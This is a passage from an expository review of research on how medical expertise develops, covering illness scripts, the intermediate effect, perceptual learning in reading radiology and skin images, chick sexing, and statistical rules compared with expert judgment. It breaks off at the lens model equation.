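Psychologists had already used the word "script" for what people know about everyday events such as going to a restaurant. Someone with a restaurant script expects a menu after sitting down, even if nobody has mentioned one. An illness script has similar default values, which the physician replaces with facts about the patient, much as a chess master fills the slots of a template. Unlike a diner, who knows which script applies, a physician usually has to choose among several that might fit.

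### Why students remember more of a case than experts do

Unlike chess experts, who recall more of a position than weaker players, experienced physicians often recall less of a case than advanced students. In 1989, Boshuizen asked 48 students in their second, fourth and fifth years and 16 family physicians to read a case of prostatitis or pancreatitis and then write down what they remembered. The fourth- and fifth-years recalled nearly twice as much as the second-years, but the physicians recalled less than the fourth- and fifth-years. Several other studies have found the same rise and fall, which researchers call the intermediate effect.

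In 1988, Schmidt, Boshuizen and Pie Hobus gave a case of endocarditis to people at five levels, from first-year health sciences students, who stood in for laypeople, to specialists in internal medicine. Fourth-year medical students recalled the most. Participants also explained the case, and those who wrote longer explanations tended to recall more (the correlation was 0.57). The fourth-years tried to account for almost every detail with whatever biology they knew. The internists used only a few of the details and wrote about sepsis, aortic insufficiency and embolism, without mentioning bacteria, inflammation or the valve's infection.

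When the researchers cut the time for reading the case, the intermediate effect disappeared, and recall rose slightly with expertise. This fits the idea that students remember more because they spend longer working out the biology. Schmidt and Boshuizen tested this more directly by asking people to recall what they knew about endocarditis before they read the case. Some had 30 seconds for this and others three and a half minutes, but everyone then had 30 seconds to read. The extra preparation time helped the students remember more of the case but made no difference to the internists.

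Expert physicians might write less about biology because they have forgotten it, because they still know it but no longer use it, or because they have packed it into clinical concepts, which is called encapsulation. Boshuizen and Schmidt tried to tell these possibilities apart by asking 20 people at different levels of expertise to think aloud while reading 20 cards about a patient with acute pancreatitis, and then to explain the biology. If experts had forgotten the biology, they should mention little of it in either account. If they had only stopped using it, it should reappear in their explanations but have little to do with what they had said while thinking aloud. If they had encapsulated it, they should mention little of it at first, but their later explanations should unpack the clinical concepts they had used.

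The results favoured encapsulation. Experts mentioned less biology while thinking, but the overlap between their thoughts and their later explanations was 56.2 per cent, compared with 14.9 per cent for novices. The sample was only twenty people, though, and the novices' overlap may have been lower because they considered several diseases before choosing one, so their explanations differed from much of what they had first thought about.

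The intermediate effect also makes it harder to recognise experts by their explanations. A layperson who preferred the more thorough account of the endocarditis case would often choose the fourth-year student's over the internist's.

### What physicians learn from knowing who the patient is

According to the theory, enabling conditions are the last part of a script to develop, because physicians learn them mainly from patients. In 1987 Hobus and colleagues showed family physicians 32 cases, each with a photograph of the patient, a short medical chart and one complaint. Experienced physicians suggested the correct diagnosis in almost 40 per cent of the cases, and new physicians did so in 27 per cent. The experienced physicians also remembered more about the patients' backgrounds.

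In a second experiment, Hobus and colleagues left out the photograph and chart for some cases. Without them, the experienced physicians made little more than half as many correct diagnoses. Schmidt and Boshuizen write that the loss made only a marginal difference to the new physicians. But Custers and colleagues give figures for this experiment in which background information increased correct diagnoses by about 37 per cent for new physicians, compared with about 75 per cent for experienced ones. The new physicians therefore did use it, though less effectively.

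Custers and colleagues' own experiment also supports this. They told 30 sixth-year students and 30 family physicians the name of a disease, then showed them a patient's description one statement at a time. The patient's background and symptoms could each be typical or atypical of the disease. Participants then estimated the probability that the patient had it. On average across the versions, typical symptoms raised the estimates by about 21 percentage points in both groups. A typical background raised them by about 18 points among the physicians and 12 among the students.

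Reading speed gave weaker support. Custers and colleagues had predicted that an atypical background would slow physicians more than students, but found no reliable difference. Physicians did read fastest when the whole case was typical, at 190 milliseconds per word compared with 221 to 232 for the other versions. Students' times rose more evenly as cases became less typical.

Students might lack knowledge about patients' backgrounds, or they might have it and not think to use it. To find out which, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1998), in *The Role of Illness Scripts in the Development of Medical Diagnostic Expertise*, interviewed 90 people about 17 diseases. Half had to describe a typical patient with each disease, and the other half its "clinical picture", a phrase that doesn't draw attention to the patient. The table shows the average number of details per disease.

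| Group | Enabling conditions, typical patient | Enabling conditions, clinical picture | Fault, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-year students | 0.91 | 0.68 | 1.81 |
| Sixth-year students | 2.17 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Trainee family physicians | 2.97 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| Experienced family physicians | 2.47 | 1.57 | 0.57 |

Sixth-year students and trainees knew a lot about who gets a disease, but mentioned much less of it unless the question prompted them. Asking a student "what sort of person gets this?" might therefore be an easy way to improve a diagnosis. It would help fourth-year students less, because they had little to add even when prompted.

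Experience with patients seems to account for some of the change. Sixth-year students who had seen more patients with these diseases mentioned more enabling conditions, with a correlation of 0.63. The two were practically unrelated among trainees and experienced physicians. Custers and colleagues think that a few patients may be enough to establish this part of a script. They also capped the count at 20 patients per disease, so they could hardly distinguish physicians who had seen 30 from those who had seen 300.

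### Reasoning forward from the findings

Vimla Patel's research group at McGill University studied the direction of physicians' reasoning. In forward reasoning, a physician goes from the findings to a diagnosis (fever and a new murmur, so perhaps endocarditis). In backward reasoning, the physician starts from a possible diagnosis and asks whether it would produce the findings. When seven cardiologists explained a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, those who had diagnosed it correctly reasoned entirely forward, while those who had got it wrong tended to mix forward and backward reasoning.

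Patel, Arocha and Groen compared cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons on cases inside and outside their own fields. All of them reasoned forward about the familiar parts of a case and either ignored the unfamiliar parts or explained them by reasoning backward. Forward reasoning therefore seems to depend on knowing the disease, so specialists can lose it when a case falls outside their field.

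It's less clear that experts reach a diagnosis by reasoning forward. The evidence comes from explanations, and someone who already knows the diagnosis can easily arrange the findings to lead up to it. A physician who listens for a murmur because she suspects endocarditis is partly reasoning backward, and illness scripts are supposed to guide the search for further evidence in this way.

### Does the biology stay in use?

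Patel and her colleagues also disagree with Schmidt and Boshuizen about what happens to the biology that physicians learned as students. Monajemi (2014), in *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, calls Patel's position the two-worlds theory. On this view, biomedical science consists of principles about how the body works, clinical knowledge consists of signs and symptoms and the diseases they indicate, and expert physicians diagnose with clinical knowledge alone. According to Schmidt and Boshuizen's encapsulation theory, experts still use the biology, but as part of concepts such as "sepsis".

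Both sides can explain why physicians go back to biology when a case is unfamiliar. Patel's group found that physicians gave more biological explanations outside their specialties, and that specialists who did more research and saw fewer patients also relied on them more. These findings show that physicians can still retrieve biological knowledge, but not whether they use it, even tacitly, when they recognise an ordinary case.

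Monajemi suggests that the two sides mean different things by "biomedical knowledge". Patel's group means the normal structure and function of the body, while Schmidt and Boshuizen mean pathophysiology (what goes wrong in disease), which the script includes as the fault. This distinction may resolve some of the disagreement, but it leaves open whether knowledge of the fault affects a routine diagnosis. The review *How expertise develops in medicine* (2007) concluded that most studies fitted the encapsulation theory and that the role of biomedical knowledge remained in dispute.

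Whether physicians build their clinical concepts out of biology matters for teaching. If they do, a student who skips biology may learn terms like "sepsis" without understanding them. If clinical knowledge is separate from biology, a novice who needs to recognise only a few diseases could do without most of it.

### Diagnosis by resemblance

Physicians may also recognise a disease because the patient resembles one they have seen before. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, found that earlier examples can influence diagnosis even when people have a rule to follow. First-year medical students learned rules for diagnosing six skin diseases, practised on 24 slides, and then diagnosed new slides with the rules still in front of them.

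Some of the new slides were ambiguous. One showed lichen planus, an itchy rash, on a wrist, where it looked much like contact dermatitis. Some students had practised on a similar case of lichen planus on the wrist, and others on a similar-looking case of contact dermatitis there. The location was irrelevant to the rules. Schmidt and Boshuizen report that students were right 94 per cent of the time after practising on a similar case of the correct disease, but only 38 per cent after practising on a similar-looking case of a different disease.

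Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, studied residents (doctors training in a specialty) and general practitioners. Seeing one case of a skin disease helped them diagnose another case of the same disease more when the two looked alike, so the earlier case must have done more than remind them that the disease existed. The effect was still there two weeks later and was about the same whether doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several alternatives before choosing. Telling people to think carefully may therefore not protect them from a misleading resemblance.

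Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that expert dermatologists still misdiagnosed a significant number of slides that residents found fairly easy. They think the experts confused these slides with similar past examples. Such errors would be hard to explain if expertise consisted of mastering complicated rules.

These findings don't quite fit the idea that using remembered patients is the last stage of expertise. Allen and colleagues' first-year students relied on resemblance after seeing a single set of slides. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that students without clinical experience did better when they used a strategy based on similarity, especially with atypical cases, whereas residents had gained from a more analytic one. It seems more likely that people use past examples from the start and that experts simply have many more of them.

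It is uncertain how much this matters outside dermatology. A rash is visible all at once, so these experiments may be better evidence about reading images than about diagnosing a patient who gives their history over half an hour.

### Why one good diagnosis says little about the next

Elstein and colleagues also found that physicians who did well on one case often didn't do well on another, even when the problems were similar. Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise*, attribute this to how physicians store knowledge. A physician with a detailed script for endocarditis may have a poor one for pancreatitis, and general reasoning skill won't make up for it.

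This is plausible, but some of the variation must come from chance. A physician can misread one line of a chart or happen to have seen a similar patient the day before. A single case is like an exam with one question, and scores on two such exams would often differ even if both measured a general skill. The script theory also has some difficulty explaining the variation between similar problems, since a physician with a good script ought to do well on most cases that fit it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving physicians several cases of each disease. If scripts are responsible, scores should agree more closely within a disease than between diseases.

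Either way, a fair test of diagnostic skill needs a lot of cases. If r is the correlation between scores on any two cases, then the reliability R of the average score on n cases is

R = n · r/(1 + (n − 1) · r)

If r, the average correlation between scores on different cases, is 0.2, ten cases give a reliability of about 0.71, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8. One or two successes are therefore very weak evidence that a novice with a helper can diagnose as well as a physician.

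### Giving a novice a script, a list or a checklist

An illness script for endocarditis would fit on an index card, and students can write a fairly good one early in their training. In *‘Tell me what you know’*, Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave students at seven Brazilian medical schools five minutes to type everything they knew about heart attacks, and another five for a chronic lung disease. They analysed more than 400 answers on each disease and found few errors in any year. The typical number of correct ideas about heart attacks rose from eight in the first year to 14 in the third and 18 in the fifth. Answers also covered more aspects of the disease and became better organised, mostly between the second and third years, when students began clinical training.

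Encapsulated terms were also rare and didn't become steadily more common, which seems to count against Schmidt and Boshuizen's theory, but only weakly. The instruction to "type everything you know" invites people to unpack their knowledge, and the two researchers who scored a sample of the heart attack answers hardly agreed on which terms counted as encapsulated. Only 12 or 13 per cent of the invited students took part, and the study included no practising physicians for comparison. It mainly shows that many students can write an accurate description of a disease well before they are ready to diagnose it.

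A novice with the endocarditis card still has to decide that it applies, then notice the needle marks, hear the murmur and know that the murmur is new. A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot has a similar problem, because the patient has to decide what to mention.

A list of possible diagnoses can remind physicians of a disease, but they still have to recognise it. The reminder would seem to help, since physicians in the 1982 study often missed a disease that they hadn't thought of early on. In the study by Brooks and colleagues, doctors always had the correct diagnosis among their options, yet they still did worse on cases that didn't resemble an earlier one.

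Checklists of findings can make a beginner's diagnoses less accurate. *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning* (Ark, 2005) describes an experiment by Geoffrey Norman and colleagues in which psychology undergraduates learned to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Students who had to identify all the features before considering a diagnosis were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who started from a list of possible diagnoses and looked for supporting features. The second group reasoned backward, unlike Patel's successful cardiologists. An expert's way of reasoning may be the wrong one to teach beginners, because they don't yet have the knowledge that makes it work.

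Ark, Lee Brooks and Kevin Eva then tested whether beginners could combine analysing features with judging similarity to past cases. They taught 48 psychology undergraduates to recognise ten kinds of ECG, including a normal one, and divided them into four groups. The first had to go through a checklist of features before diagnosing. The second had to go by similarity to ECGs they had seen before. The third had both instructions and a warning not to "jump the gun". The fourth used the checklist and learned only that the practice ECGs came from the training book, which hinted that similarity might be useful. The table shows how often the students were right in the final test, in which half the ECGs were new.

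| Instruction | ECGs from training | New ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist first | 48.3% | 35.8% |
| Similarity | 48.3% | 34.2% |
| Both, stated openly | 67.5% | 45.0% |
| Both, with similarity only hinted at | 64.2% | 42.5% |

Both combined groups did better overall than either of the others. The improvement was larger for the ECGs from training, which students could have remembered, but it also appeared for the new ones. Still, the best group got more than half of the new ECGs wrong.

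The checklists show that analysis on its own led people to mark features that weren't there. The checklist-first group marked 2.21 such features per ECG, compared with 0.87 in the group that had both instructions, and found hardly any more of the features that pointed to the correct diagnosis (1.39 against 1.37). Someone who has never read an ECG can see a "widened" wave almost anywhere, and if they have no possible diagnosis in mind, they have little reason to doubt it.

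The checklist was more useful as a second step. Students in the similarity group also went through the checklist after giving their first answer, and could then revise that answer. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.4 per cent.

Danielson and colleagues' veterinary students, by contrast, seemed to benefit from listing the data first. They had studied animal medicine and probably imagined fewer abnormalities than psychology students would. A checklist's effect may thus depend on whether its user can already recognise the items on it, so the results with psychology students are a poor guide to its effect on physicians. A clinical decision rule specifies the findings and how to combine them. It leaves less to judgment than a checklist does, but someone must still record the findings correctly.

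Teaching that includes cases and feedback has given more encouraging results. The 2025 systematic review *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which fourth-year students reflected on dermatology cases and received expert feedback. These students became more accurate than those who had extra lectures or an ordinary clinical placement. Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, emphasise mixing diagnoses when students practise on ECGs. If all the examples in a set show the same disease, students don't have to work out which one it is.

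Teachers often send students to see a rare disease or a strange case of a common one, because the chance may not come again. Schmidt and Boshuizen think students who are still forming their scripts would learn more from ordinary patients with ordinary diseases. They also think these students need someone to point out the patient's age, job and habits, which many students dismiss as weaker evidence than symptoms.

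## Perceptual skill in reading images

A medical student may look straight at a small tumour on an X-ray and see nothing wrong, even if they could describe such a tumour correctly in an exam. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, have to learn where to look and how abnormal tissue differs from healthy tissue. A teacher can explain some of this in a sentence, but much of it seems to take hundreds of examples to learn.

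### What radiologists see at a glance

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who were studying how radiologists look at images by the 1970s, proposed that reading an image begins with a global impression. For example, a radiologist who opens a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, takes in its general layout and texture in a fraction of a second and may already feel that something is wrong. She then looks more closely at particular places and compares each with what she expects in healthy tissue. Finally, she decides whether anything she found is suspicious enough to report.

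Researchers can study the first impression by removing the image before the viewer has time to search it. Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, report that radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, but could not locate the abnormality. They could often do this even when they saw only the opposite breast from the one with cancer, so they can't have relied only on glimpsing the tumour.

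An earlier experiment by the same group gives a better idea of how strong the impression is. Fifty-five radiologists, with an average of 18 years of experience, looked at 100 pairs of mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds each, and rated how abnormal each pair seemed from 0 to 100. Half the pairs showed signs of cancer. Some of these dated from a year or two before the diagnosis, and the doctors who first read them had missed the signs. The group also tested 38 cytologists, who look for abnormal cells under a microscope, with images of cervical smears. Sixty people without medical training did one task or the other after a short tutorial.

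The researchers measured how well people could tell the two kinds of image apart with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, and F is the share of normal images that the person calls abnormal. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who is guessing has equal H and F, and so a d′ of zero. Someone with a d′ of 1 who is equally good with normal and abnormal images gets 69 per cent of them right.

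The radiologists had a d′ of about 1 and the cytologists about 1.2. The untrained people had a d′ of about 0.25, equivalent to 55 per cent correct, which could have been luck. When some of the radiologists and all the cytologists tried to mark the abnormality on a blank screen or outline, they chose the right area about 15 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They were no more accurate in locating it when they were more confident that an image was abnormal.

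The effect seems somewhat weaker in the radiologists' ratings than in their d′. After a quarter of a second of viewing, an abnormal mammogram had about a 64 per cent chance of receiving a higher rating than a normal one. Under the usual model, a d′ of 1 corresponds to a 76 per cent chance.

The impression is much less accurate than a proper reading, for which radiologists typically have a d′ of 2.5 to 3. It would also be of little use by itself in screening, because very few of the women screened have cancer. If five women in every 1,000 had it, a reader who was right 69 per cent of the time would flag three or four of them, along with about 308 healthy women. The researchers suggest using the impression only as a reason to look harder at an image that feels abnormal.

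Raat (2023) notes in *Getting the gist of it* that the visual properties behind the radiologists' impression are still largely unknown. It would therefore be difficult to teach this impression by explanation.

### Where experts look

The rest of the reading takes longer, and eye tracking can record it. Most eye-tracking studies are small, so *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined 73 data sets from sport, medicine, transport and other fields, covering 819 experts, 187 intermediates and 893 novices. The table shows some of the correlations it found between being an expert rather than a novice and how people looked at an image. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot.

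| Measure | Correlation with expertise | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on relevant areas | 0.53 | 185 |
| Fixations on irrelevant areas | −0.31 | 65 |
| Total number of fixations | −0.04 | 949 |
| Time until first fixation on a relevant area | −0.31 | 125 |
| Distance between fixations | 0.30 | 196 |
| Time to respond | −0.38 | 1,050 |
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 1,175 |

Experts looked at about as many spots as novices did, but chose better ones and reached the important ones sooner. They were also more accurate. For groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation.

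Only 11 of the 73 data sets, with 85 experts in total, came from medicine, while more than half came from sport. Brams, Ziv and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance*, later reviewed 73 studies, 19 of them medical. They found that in most fields, experts differed mainly in concentrating on relevant areas and ignoring the rest. In medicine, the evidence was better for Kundel and Nodine's idea that experts take in much of an image at once, including parts they aren't looking at directly.

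Kundel and Nodine also thought that the first impression guides the search. This is hard to reconcile with the glimpse experiments, in which radiologists sensed that something was wrong but had no idea where. They might get some idea of the location if the image stayed in view for longer. Experts may also find tumours quickly because they know where tumours usually grow, without needing an impression of the particular image. The glimpse experiments didn't record eye movements, so they can't show whether the first impression guides the search.

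Text annotations sometimes seem to narrow the accuracy gap between novices and experts. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that expertise correlated with accuracy at 0.35 in studies whose images had annotations, compared with 0.48 in studies whose images had none. But the two groups of studies used different tasks, and the annotated images may simply have been easier to understand.

### Three ways to miss a tumour

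Kundel and Nodine used eye movements to sort missed tumours into three kinds of error. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the tumour. In a recognition error, she looks at it briefly but notices nothing unusual. In a decision error, she looks at it long enough to suggest it caught her attention, then decides it is harmless or normal.

Even qualified radiologists often make such errors. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) cites an estimate that they make errors on 33 per cent of abnormal chest images, mostly because of how they inspect the image rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

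Eye tracking can't always distinguish the three kinds of error, because it doesn't show when a radiologist notices a tumour from the corner of her eye and dismisses it. Whether a miss counts as a recognition error or a decision error also depends on how long she must look at the tumour before researchers assume she was considering it.

The distinction is still useful because each kind of error calls for different help. Someone who forgets to check the area behind the heart can learn a fixed order for examining a chest X-ray. Brams and colleagues cite studies in which people who searched systematically detected more, and one in which training radiologists to search this way reduced their errors. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram can also prevent search errors. But neither would help much when a novice looks at the right spot and can't tell a tumour from a blood vessel.

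### One minute of instruction about chicks

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them as soon as they hatch, a month before a rooster's comb appears. Professional chick sexers open the chick's vent and look at the "bead", a structure inside about the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy. According to Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), they often claim to have no idea how they do it.

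In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) wanted to know whether a novice could learn to sex chicks from a short description. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without working out how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male's bead bulged outwards, while the female's was flat or curved inwards.

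They then asked students and staff at two universities to sort the same 18 pictures into males and females. One group spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet before sorting the pictures again in a different order. Their instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or just above them. If the swelling there was round and full, like a ball or a watermelon, the chick was male. If it was flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, the chick was female.

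With instructions, the novices' accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Sixteen people who tried again without the instructions fell from 59 to 54 per cent, so the second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Five professional sexers averaged 72 per cent on the same pictures. After instruction, the novices also tended to have trouble with the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

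The novices hadn't become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles about variations in chick anatomy and included many rare types. The professionals had never seen such pictures. With a live chick, they can also change the pressure of their thumbs and watch how the bead moves. After Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how common each type is, the professionals had 84 per cent and the instructed novices 90 per cent.

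Biederman and Shiffrar also found their rule by studying the same pictures they used in the test, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. A test with new pictures would have been more convincing, though some of the sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy" unprompted.

Even 90 per cent accuracy would not be good enough for the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid chick sexers one cent per correct bird and charged them 35 cents per mistake. A novice who got 90 per cent of 1,000 chicks right would earn $9 and owe $35. To break even, a sexer had to be right 35 times out of 36, or about 97 per cent of the time. The professionals estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent, and just over three years to reach their best level of more than 99 per cent. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types.

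A minute of instruction could achieve so much because one feature decided most cases, and the instructions could give its exact location. The feature was also easy to judge, since a bulge is recognizable from almost any angle. Biederman and Shiffrar point out that people are quick to see whether an edge is straight or curved, but slow and inaccurate at judging how long or how curved it is. They give a similar rule for telling apart drawings of seven tanks, of which only the Warsaw Pact tanks had turrets with a completely rounded rear. They accept that some categories may have no such feature.

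### When a list of features does harm

Words can also make diagnosis worse. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found this in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* (2004), which used photographs of skin diseases and other conditions. They prepared a full and accurate description of each photograph, listing more features than physicians usually mention. Clinicians with different amounts of experience tried to diagnose each case from the description alone, and then from the photograph. Others started with the photographs. Among experienced clinicians, those who had read the descriptions first did worse at diagnosing the photographs than those who had not.

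The descriptions contained nothing false, but a list of features doesn't show how they fit together or which matters most. A round, red, scaly patch could be ringworm, psoriasis or a form of eczema, and a dermatologist who sees it may recognise it from details that are hard to describe. The clinicians may also have settled on a wrong diagnosis while reading and been reluctant to give it up when they saw the photograph. Having them read the description without making a diagnosis would help separate these explanations.

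Beginners improved when Biederman and Shiffrar taught them a general rule for sexing chicks, while experienced clinicians got worse when Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues gave them a description of one skin case. The type of image, the viewers' experience, or the use of a general rule rather than a description of one case could explain the different results.

A fairer comparison is with beginners who learn a rule about skin. The best-known such rule is the ABCD rule for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in which people look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter of more than six millimetres. The review *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners* reports that teaching novices such rules has little effect on their accuracy, and that they can learn to detect melanoma without any rule, from harmless and cancerous examples shown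 side by side.

The features in the ABCD rule are easy to name, and anyone can find the mole, so a novice needs more than a name and a location. Apart from diameter, which can be measured with a ruler, the features are all matters of degree. A beginner doesn't know how irregular a border has to be before it is a bad sign. Harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, so no single feature settles the diagnosis the way the bead usually settles a chick's sex.

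A verbal rule for reading images is therefore most likely to work when one feature is enough to decide most cases, words can direct a beginner to it, and the beginner can reliably tell whether it is present. The psychology students in Ark's ECG experiment had names for everything on their checklist, but often ticked abnormalities that weren't there. When several uncertain features matter, someone also has to decide how much weight to give each, and a formula may do this better than a person.

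### Learning from hundreds of examples

If nobody can describe the important features well enough, a teacher can show the learner many examples. Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleague Sally Krasne have developed perceptual and adaptive learning modules for this purpose. The learner sees an image, chooses a category, and finds out at once whether the answer is right before going on to the next image. The software gives more practice on the categories the learner finds difficult. Because the images keep changing, learners can't just memorise the answers and have to find out what the members of a category have in common. The same review reports that every study it collected on these modules had excellent results for the accuracy of medical students or residents.

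Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, used simpler training that did not adapt to the learner to teach psychology students ten types of skin lesion. Some were cancers and others were harmless, such as warts and ordinary moles. On each trial, the students saw two magnified photographs, clicked on the one that matched a given name, and then saw the correct name under each. They completed 500 trials over two sessions two days apart. At ten seconds per trial, this would take less than an hour and a half.

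The students correctly named 17 per cent of the lesions before training and 73 per cent afterwards. Guessing among the test's ten options would give 10 per cent. All the test images were new to them, so they had learned something about the types of lesion, not just remembered particular photographs.

Jacoby and Kellman included 31 of the 49 students in these results. They excluded 15 who failed attention checks and three who improved too little in the test. Leaving out those three makes the training look better than it was, but only slightly. Even if none of them had improved at all, the average gain for the 34 attentive students would have been about 51 percentage points instead of 55.

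The training also seemed to change how the photographs looked to the students. Before and after it, they rated the similarity of pairs of unlabeled lesions on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.23 for lesions of the same type and fell from 4.24 to 3.97 for lesions of different types.

The students might have silently named the lesions and rated those with the same name as more similar. Jacoby and Kellman checked for this with pairs of types that have similar names, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If names had influenced the ratings, students should have rated these pairs as more similar after training. Instead, the ratings fell about as much as those for other pairs of different types. Shared words are therefore less likely to have affected the ratings, but students could still have relied on the full names.

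These gains are impressive for so little training, but the final test came straight after the second session, so it is hard to say how long they would last. The study also had no group that spent the same time studying descriptions or ordinary lessons. The test used two clear photographs of each type, whereas doctors see many more harmless lesions than cancers, including some that don't look typical.

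Examples can also help people make a diagnosis without having learned from them beforehand. Dermatologists and computer scientists in Edinburgh gave medical students and members of the public a program with 68 reference photographs of five kinds of skin lesion. To diagnose a new photograph, participants picked the reference picture that looked most like it, and the program showed them further pictures until they were satisfied with the match. With the program, the medical students identified 99 per cent of the lesions and the members of the public 96 per cent. Students without it identified 16 per cent at the start of a two-week dermatology placement and 51 per cent at the end.

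This comparison is biased in the program's favor, because the students without it had to remember and write down the name of each disease. Everyone who used the program only had to find a match, and the pictures always included the right kind of lesion. They relied on the collection, and nobody tested what they could do without it. Matching pictures may be enough for a patient who wants to know whether to see a doctor about a mole, provided that the collection includes the patient's condition.

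### Does a trained eye take years?

Unlike the skill at reading skin lesions that Jacoby and Kellman trained, the ability to form a global impression of a mammogram has so far appeared mainly in people with long experience. The glimpse experiment compared radiologists and cytologists who had at least five years of practice only with people who had no medical training, so its results don't show whether the skill takes years, months or days of the right practice.

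Experience accumulates slowly partly because abnormal images are rare. The radiologists in the experiment read between 1,000 and 15,000 cases a year. At five cancers per 1,000 women, someone who read 5,000 screening mammograms a year would see about 25 cancers, and might not learn about any she had missed until much later. In Jacoby and Kellman's training, students saw each type of lesion 100 times in two sessions and were always told immediately what it was. Chick sexers also see some types rarely, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these might save them years of waiting for examples.

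Some researchers have begun to test people with much less experience. *Assessing Rapid Visual Perception in Medical Students Trained in Ultrasound* (2025) describes a test for medical students who had 14 hours of ultrasound training, either two days or six months earlier, and graduate students who had none. The students see each image for a fifth of a second, then choose from several descriptions of it. This is a good way to find out whether a short course can teach people to recognise an image at a glance. Sensing that an image is abnormal may be harder to learn than recognising what it shows. To test that, researchers could train novices on a few thousand mammograms with known outcomes, then show them new ones for a quarter of a second each, right after training and again several months later.

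For now, the best evidence that a brief explanation can teach people to read images comes from chick sexing, where most of the information was in one small bulge. With skin lesions, a few hours of examples and feedback seem to work better than a verbal rule, at least for typical cases. Nobody has yet shown that a novice can acquire the radiologist's first impression by either method. Acquiring it may take years of practice, or it may only require seeing more abnormal mammograms than most radiologists see in their first few years.

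## Replacing expert judgment with a rule

Seeing the signs of a disease and combining them into a judgment are different skills. A pathologist may notice scarring, dead tissue and several kinds of abnormal cell in one biopsy, and must then form a single opinion about how ill the patient is. If experts are good at seeing the signs but poor at combining them, a formula could do the combining, and might even let people with less training do some of the expert's work.

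### Nine features and one overall rating

In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn published a study that separated the two skills. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, and also rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had lived.

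*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and survival time were all practically zero, and that some pointed in the wrong direction. Einhorn also developed formulas that predicted survival from the nine separate ratings. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that these predictions had a modest but statistically significant relation to survival. The pathologists had therefore recorded useful information from the slides, but their overall ratings didn't reflect it.

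The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pathologists. They rated how severe the disease was, not how many months the patient would live, and survival also depends on things that a slide doesn't show, such as the patient's age. The formulas also had an advantage because Einhorn set their weights using actual survival times. Still, one would expect patients with more severe disease to die sooner, and the pathologists' overall ratings didn't show this pattern.

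Other evidence suggests that experts do better at judging separate features than at giving an overall verdict. *Making decisions from an interview* found that mechanically combining interviewers' ratings on separate dimensions was more accurate than using their global judgments. But experts don't read every feature equally well. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) compared nine pathologists and found relatively good agreement on whether a slide contained nodules or lacunar cells (a type of abnormal cell), which implies that they agreed less on other features.

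### The lens model

Psychologists often analyse such judgments with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the cues to a lens through which a person views something they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. The person's judgment is accurate to the extent that each cue's influence on it matches that cue's relation to the truth.

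In an early application from 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four aspects of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The psychologists' estimates typically had a correlation of 0.47 with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 breaks such a correlation into parts:

r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

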